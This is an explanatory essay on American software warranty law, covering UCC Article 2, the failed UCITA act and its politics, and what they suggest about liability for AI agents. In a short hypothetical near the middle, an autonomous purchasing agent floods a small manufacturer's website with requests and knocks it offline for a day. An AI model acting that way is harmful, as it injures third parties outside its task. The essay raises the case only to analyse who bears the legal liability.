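# Failed attempts to codify software warranties and what they suggest about liability for AI agents

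## What a default warranty does and who writes American commercial law

A warranty is a promise about the quality of something sold. In the United States most warranty law comes from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commercial dealings that the states enact. Its drafters wrote Article 2, the part on sales, in the 1940s and early 1950s for physical goods such as grain, machines and cars. Between the mid-1990s and 2009 law reformers tried several times to write comparable rules for software. None of their proposals became general law, and software sellers kept the power to refuse nearly every promise that a program will work.

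All of those proposals dealt with who pays when software fails, both when the contract is silent and when it is not. The question has come up again with AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction.

A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule cannot be removed by contract. The UCC's warranty rules are almost all defaults, so a buyer's protection depends on what the statute provides and how much of that protection the seller's paperwork removes.

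### One faulty purchase

Suppose a wholesaler of plumbing parts pays $6,000 for a stock-control program. The seller promises in a brochure that the program can track 50,000 items. Once the wholesaler has entered about 10,000, the program starts dropping orders without warning. By the time anyone notices, cancelled purchases have cost the business $80,000 in profit. Assume for now that a program counts as goods, so that Article 2 applies.

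A statement of fact or a promise about the goods is an express warranty if it forms part of the bargain, whether or not the seller uses the word "warranty". A brochure's claim that a stock program "tracks 50,000 items" qualifies, while courts treat "the best stock program on the market" as sales talk.

Even without the brochure, the wholesaler would have an implied warranty, a promise about quality that the law adds to a sale although the seller never made it. The main one is merchantability. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-314*, goods from a merchant who deals in that kind of thing must at least "pass without objection in the trade" and be fit for their ordinary purposes. A stock program that loses orders probably fails that test. According to the official comments (the drafters' explanatory notes, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own enactment), the wholesaler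 must prove that the program failed the test and that this caused the loss. The seller may then answer with evidence of careful work or evidence that something after delivery was to blame.

The other implied warranty, fitness for a particular purpose, usually depends on what the buyer and seller said to each other. Suppose the wholesaler told the sales representative that the program had to work with a certain make of barcode scanner, and bought the edition she recommended. If she had reason to know that the wholesaler needed this and was relying on her judgment, the seller has promised that the edition works with those scanners. If it doesn't, the seller has broken that promise, even if the program works well for everyone else.

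If the contract is silent, the wholesaler can ordinarily recover the difference between what the program would have been worth as promised and what it was worth as delivered, say $6,000 less $1,000, or $5,000. The wholesaler can also claim consequential damages, the losses that the failure caused in its own business. Here those are $80,000, and the wholesaler can claim them if the seller had reason to foresee such a loss when they made the deal and the wholesaler could not reasonably have prevented it. Because the seller could owe $85,000 on a $6,000 sale, software sellers rarely leave the contract silent.

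The seller's form will start with a disclaimer, a term that refuses a warranty. To remove merchantability in writing, the seller must use that word and make the term conspicuous; selling "as is" normally works too. The drafters explained in the comments that they required the word because buyers take this warranty so much for granted that excluding it risks surprising them. A term is conspicuous if a reasonable person in the buyer's position ought to have noticed it. In new comments from 2022, which the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024) reproduces, the drafters applied that test to screens. A term several hyperlinks deep is less likely to pass than one behind a single link, and a disclaimer under the heading "Warranty" may fail because the heading misleads. A competent lawyer can meet these requirements without difficulty.

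The express warranty is harder to disclaim, because a court will not normally let a general disclaimer cancel a specific promise. But the form probably also has a clause making the written document the whole agreement, which can keep the brochure out of evidence.

These terms apply only if they are part of the contract, and sellers have lost on that point. In *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), the trial judge rejected a buyer's warranty claims because of a "Limited Use License Agreement" printed on the software package. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, disagreed with the judge about the licence's legal effect and revived the claims.

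The form also contains an exclusive remedy, which limits the wholesaler to repair, replacement or a refund. Courts enforce such a term unless the remedy fails "of its essential purpose", as when a seller promises repairs but still cannot make the program work after months of trying. A separate term excludes consequential damages, and many forms also cap any remaining liability, often at the fees paid over the past year. Article 2 permits the exclusion of consequential damages unless it is unconscionable. Courts presume that it is when consumer goods injure a person, but not when the loss is commercial, as the wholesaler's is.

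Unconscionability is the main mandatory rule in this part of the UCC. A judge may refuse to enforce a term that was grossly one-sided when the parties made the contract. The drafters meant the rule to have limited effect. According to the comments in the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code's *Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2025), its aim is "the prevention of oppression and unfair surprise", and judges are not to use it to undo a division of risk just because one side had more bargaining power. The drafters listed ten older cases as illustrations, and in most of them the court read a clause narrowly instead of striking it out. In one, from Utah in 1937, the court held that a deadline for complaints about a shipment of ketchup did not apply to defects that only a microscope could reveal.

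The ketchup case is some help to a buyer whose program had a fault nobody could see. In another passage of the comments, the drafters went further and wrote that even a one-off seller who gives no warranty of merchantability must disclose hidden material defects he knows about. But the text of the section this comment explains contains no such duty. At the end of this sequence, an ordinary business buyer with a clear written form would probably get a refund of $6,000 and bear its other losses.

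### Whether a program counts as goods

All of this assumed that Article 2 covers the program, which is not obvious. Sellers usually license software instead of selling it. *It's Just Another Little Bit of History Repeating* (Murphy, 2000), in describing the trouble courts had with early disputes, explains that a sale passes title for a price, whereas a licence permits limited use and leaves title with the licensor. Goods are also "movable" things by definition, and a program that customers download, or log in to use on the seller's computers, comes with no physical object to move.

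The third difficulty is that every program of any size contains bugs. Under Article 2, a seller must deliver goods that match the contract perfectly, while a provider of services need only perform substantially. *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb 2015) puts this contrast first in explaining why it matters whether software counts as goods or services. Merchantability is more forgiving, because it depends on what the trade generally accepts. If every stock program on the market has some faults, a program with some faults is merchantable. But a judge must decide how many faults are acceptable, and how serious they may be, without settled grades like those for wheat.

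Courts applied Article 2 anyway. The leading case is the Third Circuit's *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp* (1991). Advent had developed a system that turned engineering drawings into a computer database. Unisys, a computer maker, agreed in June 1987 to sell it in the United States, then withdrew that December because it preferred to build its own. Advent sued, and a jury awarded it $4.55 million for breach of contract. Unisys, the buyer, hoped to escape the contract by arguing that it was for goods, because Article 2 requires a written record of the quantity in all but small sales and the agreements stated none. The argument had nothing to do with the software's quality. The trial judge had held that Article 2 did not apply because the deal was mainly for services.

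The appeals judges held that software is a good. They reasoned that a programmer's ideas are not goods but a program on a disk is, just as an orchestra's performance is not a good but a compact disc is. They also held that the agreement satisfied the quantity rule after all, and they ordered a new trial of the contract claim. Although the dispute was over a missing quantity, the case became the standard authority for buyers complaining of bad software. Gottlieb found that courts across the country have followed it, but scholars fault the judges for confusing a copy of a program with the copyright in it.

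The disc mattered less in later cases. When a customer named Rottner sued over PC TuneUp, a utility he had downloaded, the judge treated it as goods, so the warranty rules applied. According to LexBlog, the judge reasoned that the software was generally available, had not been designed for Rottner's needs, and was bought, downloaded and installed in a single transaction.

Other judges have used Article 2 without believing that it governs. One federal judge in Massachusetts wrote in 2002 that it "technically does not" cover software licences, but that he would assume for the time being that it did. The drafters left room for this, noting in their comments on the UCC's general provisions that courts had long extended the policy of a statute to matters outside its text and that nothing in the UCC prevents it. Courts therefore have a strong tendency to apply Article 2 to software, but no firm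 rule requires it. Reed Smith (2002), a law firm, told clients that courts generally treat programs as goods even when the agreement says "license", but that the cases are less consistent where the customer buys software without hardware. Custom programming and remote access are most likely to count as services, and a buyer of services is ordinarily owed reasonable care but gets no warranty of merchantability.

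A 2022 revision settles part of this. It covers the "hybrid transaction", a single deal that combines a sale of goods with services or a licence of other property. Even if the goods are the lesser part of the deal, Article 2's warranties still cover them. That helps someone who buys a machine with a software licence attached. It does little for someone who buys only a program, because a hybrid transaction must include a sale of goods, and whether a program counts as goods is the point in dispute.

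### Who writes the rules

Contract law in the United States belongs mainly to the states, so a uniform rule has to be enacted state by state. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC), which older sources call NCCUSL, drafts model laws for the states to adopt. It was founded in 1892, and the states and territories appoint its members, more than 300 lawyers, judges and law professors. For the UCC it works with the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors founded in 1923. According to Murphy, the partnership began when the ULC decided to replace conflicting commercial statutes with one code and wanted help with such a large job. The two bodies sent their draft to bankers, merchants, farmers' associations and others, held hearings in 1951, and reopened the finished text when interest groups that had been silent objected.

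The 2022 revision followed a similar path. The two sponsors appointed a joint committee in 2019, which met 18 times with more than 300 observers. The ALI approved the draft in May 2022 and the ULC in July. Neither vote changed the law, because each legislature had to pass its own bill. New York became the 33rd jurisdiction to adopt the revision when its governor signed a bill in December 2025 (Martinez, *New York adopts 2022 UCC amendments*, 2025). Several states had still not acted the following summer (Morgan Lewis, *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments*, 2026). A legislature may also amend the text or never enact it. Louisiana, for example, never enacted Article 2.

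Opponents of a uniform law can therefore stop it in the drafting committee, at either sponsor, or in each state legislature. The ULC can propose an act to the legislatures without the ALI, but then it cannot offer the act as part of the UCC. It did this in 1999 with the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a proposed statute on software contracts.

The ALI can also avoid going through fifty state legislatures by publishing "Principles", which recommend rules to courts, as it did for software contracts in 2009. *Software Contracting* (O'Rourke, 2007), an early draft of that work, explains that Principles are not law until a court adopts them, and that a judge may apply them as rules, use them to interpret existing law, or ignore them.

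### Contract, tort and the parties around an AI agent

The contract liability discussed so far rests on a promise and generally runs between the people who made the deal. Tort liability rests instead on a duty that exists without any promise, such as a careless driver's duty to compensate the pedestrian he hits. *Computer Software Contracts* (Rodau, 1988) notes that a computer system's failure may support both kinds of claim. The wholesaler's tort claim is weak because most American courts apply the economic loss rule, under which a buyer who loses only money when a product fails to work must rely on the contract. Tort law matters most when software injures someone, damages other property, or harms a person who never had a contract.

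An AI agent usually involves more parties. Suppose the wholesaler replaces its program with an agent that reorders parts by itself. The developer is the firm that built the AI, and the deployer is the firm that put it to work, here a software company that sells the purchasing service. The wholesaler is the user, for whom the agent acts. Calling the system an agent does not make it a legal agent, meaning a person who can bind another.

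One night, while searching for a substitute valve, the agent sends so many requests to a small manufacturer's website that the site goes down for a day. The manufacturer is a third party, meaning it has no contract with any of the others.

If the agent also orders the wrong valves, the wholesaler has a contract claim against the deployer, and the deployer may have one against the developer. Each claim is subject to the defendant's standard terms, which can disclaim warranties, exclude damages and cap liability as described for the $6,000 program. The wholesaler may have no contract with the developer at all. The manufacturer signed nothing, so no disclaimer binds it, but it can rely only on tort law. Its loss is a day's sales, and it would have to show that the developer, the deployer or the wholesaler was careless, even though none of them chose the step that did the harm.

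## The warranty rules in Article 2B and UCITA

In 1995 a joint committee of the ULC and the ALI began writing a new part of the UCC, Article 2B, for software and other digital products. The ALI withdrew in early 1999. The ULC continued and approved the text that July under the name UCITA. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.

### Why the drafters wanted a separate law

Raymond Nimmer, a law professor in Houston, wrote the drafts as the committee's reporter. He and its chairman, Carlyle Ring, published a series of papers defending the act. In *UCITA*, a statement to the Federal Trade Commission, Nimmer (2000) argued that rules made for selling horses had not suited manufactured goods, and that rules made for manufactured goods suited software no better. A software customer usually gets a licence, often for years and sometimes without receiving a copy. Nimmer wrote that a year's access to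 a newspaper's database does not resemble the sale of a toaster.

Nimmer also thought the existing law was expensive. Depending on the state and the deal, a software contract might fall under Article 2, the UCC's rules on leases, or judge-made contract law, and a seller with customers in many states could not be sure which warranties it had given or how to disclaim them. UCITA was meant to settle those questions in one statute. Its rules would mostly be defaults, because the drafters believed that commercial law should support bargains and leave regulation to other statutes. Nimmer was right that Article 2 rests on the same idea.

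Harris (2000), counsel to a software consultancy, added in *UCITA* that small developers who can reliably disclaim warranties can predict their risk, charge less, and worry less that one suit by a richer customer will destroy them. Harris also expected legal bills to fall, since nobody would have to litigate over whether a program counted as goods.

### The warranties, one at a time

UCITA applied to "computer information transactions", which included sales and licences of programs, custom development and online access. The plumbing wholesaler with the $6,000 stock program would therefore not have had to argue that a program counts as goods, a real gain regardless of what any particular warranty provided.

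**Non-infringement.** Under the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, a merchant who regularly dealt in that kind of software promised to deliver it free of rightful claims that it infringed someone's rights or used their trade secrets. Article 2 has much the same promise, but the act added another, that no claim arising from the seller's own acts would interfere with the buyer's use during the licence. The act limited the infringement promise to rights under American law unless the contract extended it, which would matter to a buyer with a warehouse in Ontario. These promises would not cover dropped orders, but they would help the wholesaler if a rival developer claimed that the stock program contained its code.

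**Express warranty.** As under Article 2, a seller's statements of fact created an express warranty if they formed part of the bargain. The drafters added the words "including by advertising". Nimmer noted that courts did not uniformly accept that advertising could create a warranty, so the addition would have strengthened a claim based on the brochure's figure of 50,000 items. The rule on demonstrations was slightly worse for the buyer. Article 2 requires goods to conform to a sample or model, but a program only had to perform "reasonably" like the one shown, allowing for differences that a reasonable buyer would notice. If the sales representative had demonstrated the program with 200 items, the seller could argue that nobody should have expected the same speed with 50,000.

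The implied warranty of merchantability was a merchant seller's promise to the end user that the program was "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such computer programs are used". Both states that enacted UCITA kept those words, in the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) and the Maryland Code's *Implied warranty* (2017). The wording comes from Article 2, but the drafters dropped Article 2's other main test, that the product would "pass without objection in the trade".

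*Moving Toward a Usable Warranty*, a proposal on Cem Kaner's website, says sellers had disliked that test because no one could predict which programs a court would think passed it. Kaner, a software-testing specialist and lawyer, attended the drafting meetings from February 1996 and became a critic of the result. The proposal called for a promise of reasonable fitness that sellers "might not feel automatically obliged to disclaim". UCITA's wording is similar but omits the word "reasonably".

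Nimmer called the old and new warranties equivalent, which is nearly right. A stock program that silently loses orders is unfit for its ordinary purpose under either warranty. The omission would hurt a buyer whose program does its job but has backups so poor that others in the trade would object. Buyers of downloaded or custom-written programs had the most to gain, because a court that treated their purchase as a service might have given them no such warranty.

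Under one rule with no counterpart in Article 2, a buyer who altered the program's code lost every warranty on the altered copy, even if the alteration was unrelated to the fault. If the wholesaler's technician had added a few lines to print labels in a second size, the wholesaler would have had to show the fault in an unaltered copy.

**Accuracy of content.** Suppose the program came with a catalogue of manufacturers' part numbers, many of them wrong. If every customer received the catalogue in the same form, UCITA classed it as "published informational content", and the seller made no implied promise that it was accurate. Nimmer defended this rule on free-speech grounds, arguing that liability without fault would discourage publishing and that electronic publishers should be treated like paper ones. A merchant who compiled data for a particular client who relied on it did impliedly promise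 reasonable care. Article 2 has no such warranty, so that client was better off under UCITA. The ordinary buyer could no longer argue that a program and its data were one product that had to be merchantable as a whole, and could not recover consequential damages for errors in published content unless the contract expressly allowed them.

**Fitness for the buyer's purpose.** The implied promise that the program would work with the wholesaler's scanners arose as it does under Article 2. The drafters made an exception for sellers paid for their time whatever the result, such as programmers on an hourly rate, who promised only reasonable effort. Nimmer presented this promise as an added protection, because buyers of services previously had no fitness warranty. But where a court would have treated a custom program as goods, the buyer would have lost a promise of results and received only a promise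 of effort.

**System integration.** If the contract instead required the seller to choose the program, the scanners and the server, and the wholesaler relied on the seller's skill, UCITA added an implied promise that the parts would work together. Nimmer said that no other law contained this warranty. A buyer could probably have reached a similar result under Article 2 by arguing that the whole system was unfit for a purpose the seller knew about, but an explicit rule would have made that argument unnecessary. The warranty covered only systems that combined programs with goods, so it did not apply when two programs were incompatible.

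**Disclaimer.** Sellers could disclaim all of these implied warranties. To disclaim merchantability, they had to use that word, "quality" or something similar, and the disclaimer had to be conspicuous. Article 2 is stricter about the wording, so buyers got slightly less warning under the new rules. A disclaimer of the accuracy warranty only had to mention accuracy, and could be in small print. Sellers could also disclaim all the implied quality warranties at once, using either a model sentence the drafters supplied or the words "as is". Only the warranties about infringement and interference needed separate wording. Express warranties survived a disclaimer that contradicted them, as they do under Article 2.

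### The wholesaler's purchase under UCITA

Suppose the wholesaler reads the brochure and pays $6,000 on an order page that says a licence will follow. A disc arrives a week later. During installation, the screen shows several pages of terms above an "I agree" button, and someone in the office clicks it.

In *Step-Saver*, the buyer defeated terms that had arrived on the software's packaging. UCITA would have made that much harder. Terms that a buyer first saw after paying became part of the contract if the buyer had reason to expect them, had a chance to read them, could return the program for a refund, and then signalled agreement, for which a click was enough. The terms applied even if the buyer had not read them, because a party who agreed to a form took on its contents "without regard to the party's knowledge or understanding" of them. The seller could prove agreement without a record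 of the click by showing that the buyer had used the program and could not have installed it without clicking.

Geoffrey Hazard, then director of the ALI, told the drafters in May 1998 that customers who were presented with fixed terms after the sale were far from voluntarily assuming an obligation. Nimmer replied that courts generally enforced such terms already and that UCITA added safeguards. Recent cases supported him, notably a 1997 decision against buyers of Gateway computers. But Kaner (2000), in *Software Engineering and UCITA*, reported that the committee then revising Article 2 had repeatedly refused to write that decision into its draft. The enforceability of such terms was still in dispute, and UCITA would have resolved it in sellers' favor.

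Kaner overstated the rule when he wrote that customers outside the "mass market" had to accept late terms without any right to return the product. Under the text, late terms could bind a business that bought a delivered copy only if it had that right, with narrow exceptions such as later changes to an existing contract. Businesses paying mainly for something other than a copy, such as online access, could be bound without it. They were a small group in 1999, but most business software is now sold that way.

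Mass-market buyers also got back the cost of returning the program and of undoing changes the installation had made to their computers. All consumers counted as mass-market buyers, but a business did only if it had bought, on ordinary retail terms, something the seller offered to the general public. Kaner and Pels pointed out in *High-Tech Warranty Project* that an internet access contract, a site licence or an order for more than a copy or two could disqualify a purchase. An off-the-shelf program for plumbing businesses probably never qualified.

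Clicking to accept the terms also removed the implied warranties, because the terms included an "as is" paragraph in capitals. A whole-agreement clause could still exclude the statements in the brochure, as under Article 2. Nimmer told the commission that a mass-market form could not change what the parties had expressly agreed. But the section he was describing is subject to the same rule on whole-agreement clauses, so a seller could weaken the protection with a sentence that most forms already contained.

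The next clause chooses the law and courts of Virginia, although the wholesaler is in Ohio. The UCC then let parties choose only a state with a reasonable relation to the deal, and UCITA had no such limit. Consumers kept the mandatory rules of the state whose law would have applied without the clause, which was the state where the disc arrived if they received one and the seller's state if they downloaded the program. Nimmer argued that any other rule would force an online seller to comply with the law of every state and country, and Harris thought it essential that a small firm could learn one state's law instead of fifty. The rule alarmed customers, and Reed Smith warned clients in September 1999 that if the home states of the big publishers passed UCITA, its effects could reach the publishers' customers in every state.

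Under the uniform text, a court could reject the chosen forum only if it was both "unreasonable and unjust". The wording in the Code of Virginia is "unreasonable or unjust", which makes the forum easier to challenge. Under either version, the wholesaler would probably have to hire a lawyer in Virginia, which is hard to justify for a $6,000 refund.

The buyer's larger loss is the $80,000 in cancelled purchases, which the form excludes as consequential damages. If the seller's repairs do not work, the agreed remedy has failed of its essential purpose, and courts applying Article 2 disagree about whether the exclusion still holds. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* sorts the decisions into three groups: some courts let the buyer recover consequential damages, some enforce the exclusion, and some decide case by case.

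Under UCITA, if the agreed remedy failed, the exclusion of consequential damages failed with it, unless the contract expressly made the exclusion independent. This default favoured buyers more than many courts did, but sellers' lawyers could see from the rule which sentence to add to avoid it. With that sentence in the contract, the wholesaler would have lost the $80,000 even in a state where judges had sided with buyers.

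The wholesaler's remaining argument is that the exclusion is unconscionable. On the natural reading of Article 2, as it stands in the N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, a business buyer may still try to prove this, though without a presumption in its favour. Under the corresponding words in UCITA, which Virginia enacted unchanged, excluding damages for a commercial loss "is not unconscionable". Read literally, that wording rules out the wholesaler's argument.

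A buyer can still recover direct damages when a contract excludes consequential damages. Bean Kinney's *Damages Under the Virginia Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2021) describes a suit by Blue Line Media against the firm it had hired to build an employment website, a project that ran far over budget and schedule. The contract excluded incidental and consequential damages, yet the jury awarded 90 per cent more than the contract price. Under UCITA, the direct damages for a buyer who had rightly rejected a program included the price paid plus the extra cost of a reasonable substitute. If a working stock program costs $9,000, the wholesaler could claim $9,000 in all. Sellers can also avoid paying the extra cost of a substitute by stating that a refund is the only remedy.

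The wholesaler could also have run out of time to sue. By default, UCITA gave it longer than Article 2, which generally allows four years from delivery. UCITA allowed up to a year after discovery of the fault, with a limit of five years from delivery. But a business contract could cut the period to one year from delivery. If the wholesaler entered its ten-thousandth item in month fourteen, it would have discovered the fault two months after that deadline.

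So a well-drafted form would have left the wholesaler with a refund, as under Article 2, and fewer arguments for getting more. If the seller had known of the fault and kept quiet, the wholesaler might still have sued for fraud, which UCITA left to other law.

### The drafters' claims against the text

Nimmer's claim that consumers would be better off under UCITA than under Article 2 is true of UCITA's default rules. Besides adding new warranties, UCITA let consumers get out of some mistaken online orders and barred sellers from remotely disabling mass-market software to enforce their rights. These protections are useful, but nearly all of them concern how the sale is made and enforced, and a seller's form could still disclaim any implied warranty that the program worked.

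Some of the claim was overstated. Nimmer listed as a consumer protection a ban on disclaiming damages for personal injury caused by a program inside consumer goods. The text creates only a presumption against such disclaimers, and it does not cover a program that a consumer buys separately. He also stressed that UCITA left state consumer law in place. But by his count about eighteen states had changed Article 2's rules on disclaimers, mostly for consumers, and Maryland prohibited disclaimers in consumer sales. Moving software out of Article 2 put in doubt whether those changes would still apply to it. Nimmer said only that he expected states to consider the same policies, "if appropriate", when they took up UCITA.

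He had a stronger case on clarity. UCITA would have ended the dispute over whether a program is goods, which courts had settled only by habit, but it created others. It did not cover a program inside a car unless giving buyers access to the program was ordinarily a material purpose of selling such cars. Which warranty applied depended on the line between a program and its content, and Nimmer conceded that the line between kinds of content would produce some difficult cases. Uniformity depended on the state legislatures, and Virginia's began to rewrite the text almost at once. Its version, unlike the original, applies Virginia law to contracts that don't specify which law governs.

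"Freedom of contract" describes the act accurately only if it means freedom to use one's own form. A negotiated contract between two large firms fits Nimmer's picture well. The contract the wholesaler accepted with a click does not, because the wholesaler could only accept or refuse the terms. Nimmer answered this sort of complaint by pointing to the lack of reported consumer cases about software warranties. That is weak evidence, because few people will sue when the usual contract offers only a refund, whether the software is good or bad.

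A buyer presented with a well-drafted standard form therefore had practically no warranty of merchantability under UCITA. The buyer had little more under Article 2, and UCITA's warranty sections changed little. Kaner's complaint that UCITA introduced "a wide range of customer-unfriendly rules" fits its provisions on assent, choice of law and remedies much better, because those closed off the ways buyers had sometimes escaped a form's terms.

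The implied warranties would have been hardest on sellers without a lawyer. A large publisher would routinely disclaim them, while a lone programmer who sold a utility without any terms would have implicitly promised that it was merchantable and infringed nobody's rights. Harris thought UCITA helped such people because it supplied the disclaimer wording they needed, but they had to know the wording existed. Even selling the software "as is" would not have removed the warranty against infringement.

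Developers who gave their software away were exposed in the same way. Perens wrote in *Comment To FTC On Software Warranties And UCITA*, a notice about the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, that UCITA and other proposed laws would "require" warranties on software that people gave away. "Require" is too strong for a default that developers could disclaim, but he was right that the uniform warranty sections had no exception for free programs. In 2004, Virginia's legislature exempted free software from the warranties of merchantability and non-infringement. A small developer who charges for a program there still gives both warranties unless he disclaims them.

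## Why UCITA was abandoned

UCITA needed the ALI's approval to join the UCC and the state legislatures' approval to become law. By custom, the ULC also sought approval from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. Between 1997 and 2003, UCITA's sponsors failed to win approval from the ALI, then from nearly all the legislatures, and finally from the ABA.

### The ALI's withdrawal

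The software industry did not want a uniform law at first. According to Kinstlick (2000), in *Examining the Impact of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)*, custom developers argued against one until mass-market publishers, who favoured one, came to dominate the industry. Kinstlick was a lobbyist for Prudential, an insurer that opposed the act. In 1991 a study committee of the two sponsors proposed revising Article 2 and settling the status of software. Nimmer suggested a "hub" of general contract rules with separate chapters for sales and licences. In 1995 the ULC's executive committee overruled the Article 2 drafters and adopted the proposal of a trade association, the Business Software Alliance, for a separate software article.

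ALI members objected twice, including in a May 1997 resolution that called for substantial change to the draft's treatment of intellectual property. The drafting committee refused and instead added a clause making any provision unenforceable to the extent that federal law overrides it. Kaner pointed out that the Constitution already makes such provisions unenforceable.

The second objection concerned terms that customers see only after paying. Hazard criticised these terms to the drafters on May 2, 1998, and an anonymous personal attack on him circulated at the meeting the next morning. Three days after his remarks, two law professors, Jean Braucher and Peter Linzer, circulated a motion stating that the draft had "not reached an acceptable balance" on assent to standard forms and needed "fundamental revision". ALI members adopted the motion at their annual meeting that month. (Kaner places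 Hazard's criticism after the vote, but his footnotes give these dates.) The committee did not make the revisions. In that summer's draft, it dismissed most public statements about the article's effect on consumer protection as "political efforts to mislead".

In December 1998, an ad hoc ALI committee concluded that the draft would not be satisfactory by the summer of 1999, when the ULC meant to finish. On April 7, 1999, the two bodies announced that the draft would not become part of the UCC. The ALI's council had "significant reservations" about some key provisions and about the draft's "overall clarity and coherence". Braucher (2000), in *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)*, wrote that the sponsors had never before split over a UCC project. The ALI had no power to stop the ULC from continuing alone, as the ALI's director told members that May.

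The three ALI members of the drafting committee declined to advise on the renamed act. At the ULC's annual meeting in July, where each state has one vote, a motion to table the act failed with a dozen votes in favor. The commissioners approved it after the ULC's president, according to Braucher, conceded that it was flawed and asked them to approve it anyway so that the legislatures could give it a "field test".

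### Two enactments and four bomb shelters

The ULC had early success in Virginia and Maryland. In Virginia, an advisory committee that included the chairman of UCITA's drafting committee recommended the act after a very brief study, and the governor urged the legislature to pass it. The legislature did so in 2000, but postponed the effective date to July 1, 2001, and set up a commission to look into users' complaints in the meantime. In Maryland, House leaders sponsored the bill, which took effect on October 1, 2000. Supporters had told legislators that UCITA would attract high-tech jobs. Braucher replied that a company anywhere could get the act's advantages by choosing Virginia's or Maryland's law in its contracts.

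No other state enacted UCITA. Kinstlick described what happened to the bills of 2000. The Illinois sponsor shelved the bill after hearing from Caterpillar and John Deere, two of the state's big manufacturers. Oklahoma's sponsor met insurers and others, then agreed not to seek enactment that year without a consensus. Delaware's House tabled its bill after hearings. Legislators in Arkansas worried about the level of opposition and doubted that anyone could resolve the dispute before their next session.

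Some legislatures went further and protected their residents from UCITA, which a seller could otherwise apply to them through a choice-of-law clause even if their state had refused to enact it. In 2000, Iowa put a "bomb shelter" provision in its statute on electronic transactions. If an Iowa resident was a party to the contract, a clause choosing the law of a UCITA state had no effect and Iowa law applied. If the plumbing wholesaler had been in Des Moines, the clause choosing Virginia law would have failed, and the wholesaler could have made its arguments under Iowa's version of Article 2.

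The Iowa provision was due to expire in 2001, but the legislature later removed the time limit. West Virginia and North Carolina enacted bomb shelters in 2001 and Vermont in 2003, according to an American Library Association newsletter forwarded in Okerson's *ALA News Re. NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003). Four states had then legislated against UCITA, twice as many as had adopted it.

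### The coalitions

Software publishers and all or nearly all of their trade associations supported UCITA. So did computer makers such as Compaq, as well as DaimlerChrysler and the online publishers West and Lexis. West had a particular reason to support it because, as Kaner noted, a court had ruled in 1998 that the company could not use copyright to control public-domain material in its legal database. Licence terms might therefore be the only way left to restrict what customers did with that material.

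Professional software developers mostly opposed UCITA. Kaner (2000), in *Why You Should Oppose UCITA*, listed as opponents the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the field's two main professional societies, and the Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department had founded. The ACM's president feared that the act would lower professional standards because it let publishers escape responsibility even for faults they knew about at the time of sale. An association of independent computer consultants sent a representative to several drafting meetings, failed to get its changes adopted, and came out against the act. This opposition was awkward for UCITA's supporters because Harris had presented the act as a protection for small developers.

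All consumer organisations opposed the act. The attorneys general of 24 states and Georgia's consumer-protection administrator objected to it in two letters of July 1999, and Federal Trade Commission staff sent two critical letters. Fifty professors of intellectual property law and 45 professors of contract and commercial law also wrote in opposition. Five national library associations opposed the act too, and some of them helped to found the coalition that became Americans for Fair Electronic Commerce Transactions (AFFECT).

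Opposition on that scale from academics and consumer advocates is common in commercial law reform, but it was unusual for so many large companies to join them. Boeing, Johnson & Johnson, Philip Morris, several telephone companies and dozens of insurers raised concerns. The Society for Information Management (2003), which represented technology executives from more than 2,200 major corporations, called the act "unfairly biased" towards technology vendors.

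One practical fear among company lawyers was that an employee could bind the firm by clicking to accept a licence. Kaner gave the example of a free Intel program for adding picture effects to web pages. About halfway through its 1,228-word licence, the user agreed that anything made with the program belonged to Intel. Company lawyers thought that courts would not enforce the worst of such terms under existing law but might well enforce them under UCITA, so they would have to review the licence for every program anyone installed.

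The other fear was that a vendor would switch off software remotely during a dispute. The cosmetics company Revlon had reportedly lost several days' business that way. UCITA's supporters said it restricted this remedy because the customer had to agree to it in the contract and receive notice first. Kinstlick answered that as of late 1999 only one court had tolerated the practice, while several had awarded damages for it. She added that a separate section let a vendor disable software without notice when a licence expired or too many people were using it. The ULC banned remote shutdown as a remedy in mass-market contracts in 2000, but the ban did not protect companies with negotiated or specialised licences.

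Razook explains in *The Politics and Promise of UCITA* why the ULC misjudged these companies. A manufacturer that buys steel also sells machines, so it accepts warranty disclaimers from its suppliers because it uses them on its own customers. Companies that buy software rarely sell it. Boeing is nearly always the customer, so it gains very little from a law that enforces the seller's form. The ULC had copied the UCC's respect for freedom of contract but lacked the business support that the UCC had.

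Robert Scott, a law professor who sat briefly on the committee to revise Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, wrote in Gold and Gordon's *The American Law Institute* (2023) that academics had drafted the original article with little interest from industry. Banks and finance companies wanted the articles on credit and secured lending, and their support carried the whole code through the legislatures. Once the ALI withdrew, UCITA had to pass as a separate act, without that support.

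### How the carve-outs worked

The ULC dealt with some opponents by exempting some of their transactions. Film studios, newspaper and magazine publishers, record companies and telecommunications firms negotiated exemptions from the Virginia bill for specified transactions. Maryland kept those exemptions and added a partial one for insurance. In the summer of 2000 the ULC wrote the industry exclusions into the uniform text. Kinstlick expected the film and broadcasting industries to keep quiet from then on.

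These concessions were easy to make, because a studio mainly wanted its own business left alone and software publishers had no stake in that business. Insurers were harder to satisfy because they objected as customers, and early estimates put the cost of the act to them at tens of millions of dollars a year. The ULC offered them an exclusion for certain agreements between insurers and policyholders, but Kinstlick thought there were "few, if any" such agreements. The ULC also took the exclusion's wording from Delaware's failed bill instead of using the wording Maryland had enacted, which was an odd choice for a body that promotes uniformity.

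Industries had sought exclusions from UCITA for themselves, and Maryland's attorney general asked the legislature for one covering all consumer transactions. The legislature refused, but he won some modest amendments, the most important of which extended the state's consumer protection statute to contracts under UCITA. When the ULC added the industry exclusions to the uniform text, it left out Maryland's consumer amendments.

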